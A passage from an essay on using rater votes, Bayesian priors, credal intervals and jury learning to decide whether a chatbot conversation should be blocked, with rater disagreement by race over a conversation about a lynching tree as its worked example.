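An interval also shows when a decision depends on the prior. If wrongly blocking an output is as bad as wrongly showing it, a developer with a uniform prior will block output A, while one with the prior resembling DICES-350 will show it. Neither developer can tell from a single probability that the same votes would support the opposite decision under the other prior. A's interval shows this because it extends to both sides of 0.5.

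A careful Bayesian can get the same warning by repeating the analysis with several priors and reporting where the decision changes. The range of results is then effectively a credal set, but people still dispute what to do when the priors disagree. A Bayesian could put probabilities on the priors, but their weighted average is again a single number for each decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that such an average can't justify a common pattern of choices about Ellsberg's urn. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet against red than against blue, because they prefer red's known odds, but no single probability makes both choices best.

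A hierarchical model is probably the better default when a developer has to decide which of many outputs to block. It always gives a decision, it can show which outputs deserve more ratings, and the developer can test its forecasts. The interval is most useful as a check on outputs that have few ratings or are unlike anything raters have seen.

### Whose objections count

Neither approach determines which reference population to use, and more ratings or a better prior wouldn't either. Guerdan and colleagues note that the raters could represent all of a system's users in a region, a demographic group or a set of experts. For example, 36% of White raters and 70% of Black raters called the conversation about the lynching tree unsafe. If wrongly blocking it would be as bad as wrongly showing it, the developer should block it for a reference population with the same mix as the DICES-350 raters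 (θ = 0.59), but show it for one that is 80% White and 20% Black (θ = 0.43).

The population matters less when all groups are on the same side of the cut-off. If missing a harm is four times as bad as a wrongful block, the cut-off is 0.2. The developer should then block the conversation for any mix of these two groups.

But someone has to choose the cut-off too. Guerdan and colleagues call it "a policy determination", and mention that the creators of Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments, set theirs at 0.5. Here it came from how bad each of the two mistakes is relative to the other, and no number of votes can show how bad each should be considered. The calculation also gives every person's objection the same weight, although the conversation makes light of violence against Black people. In the population that is 80% White, if the two mistakes are equally bad, blocking becomes the better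 choice once an objection from a Black user counts slightly more than twice as much as one from a White user. Whether it should count that much is a question of fairness, not probability.

Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes part of this choice explicit. A model learns to predict how each rater would label an item. The developer specifies the make-up of a jury, for example how many of its twelve members should come from each group. The system draws many such juries from the pool of raters, predicts their members' votes, and bases its verdict on them.

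For the lynching conversation, a jury of ten White and two Black raters would have an expected unsafe share of 0.42, and a jury with six of each would have 0.53. The developer still has to decide who sits on the jury and how many votes it takes to block a reply.
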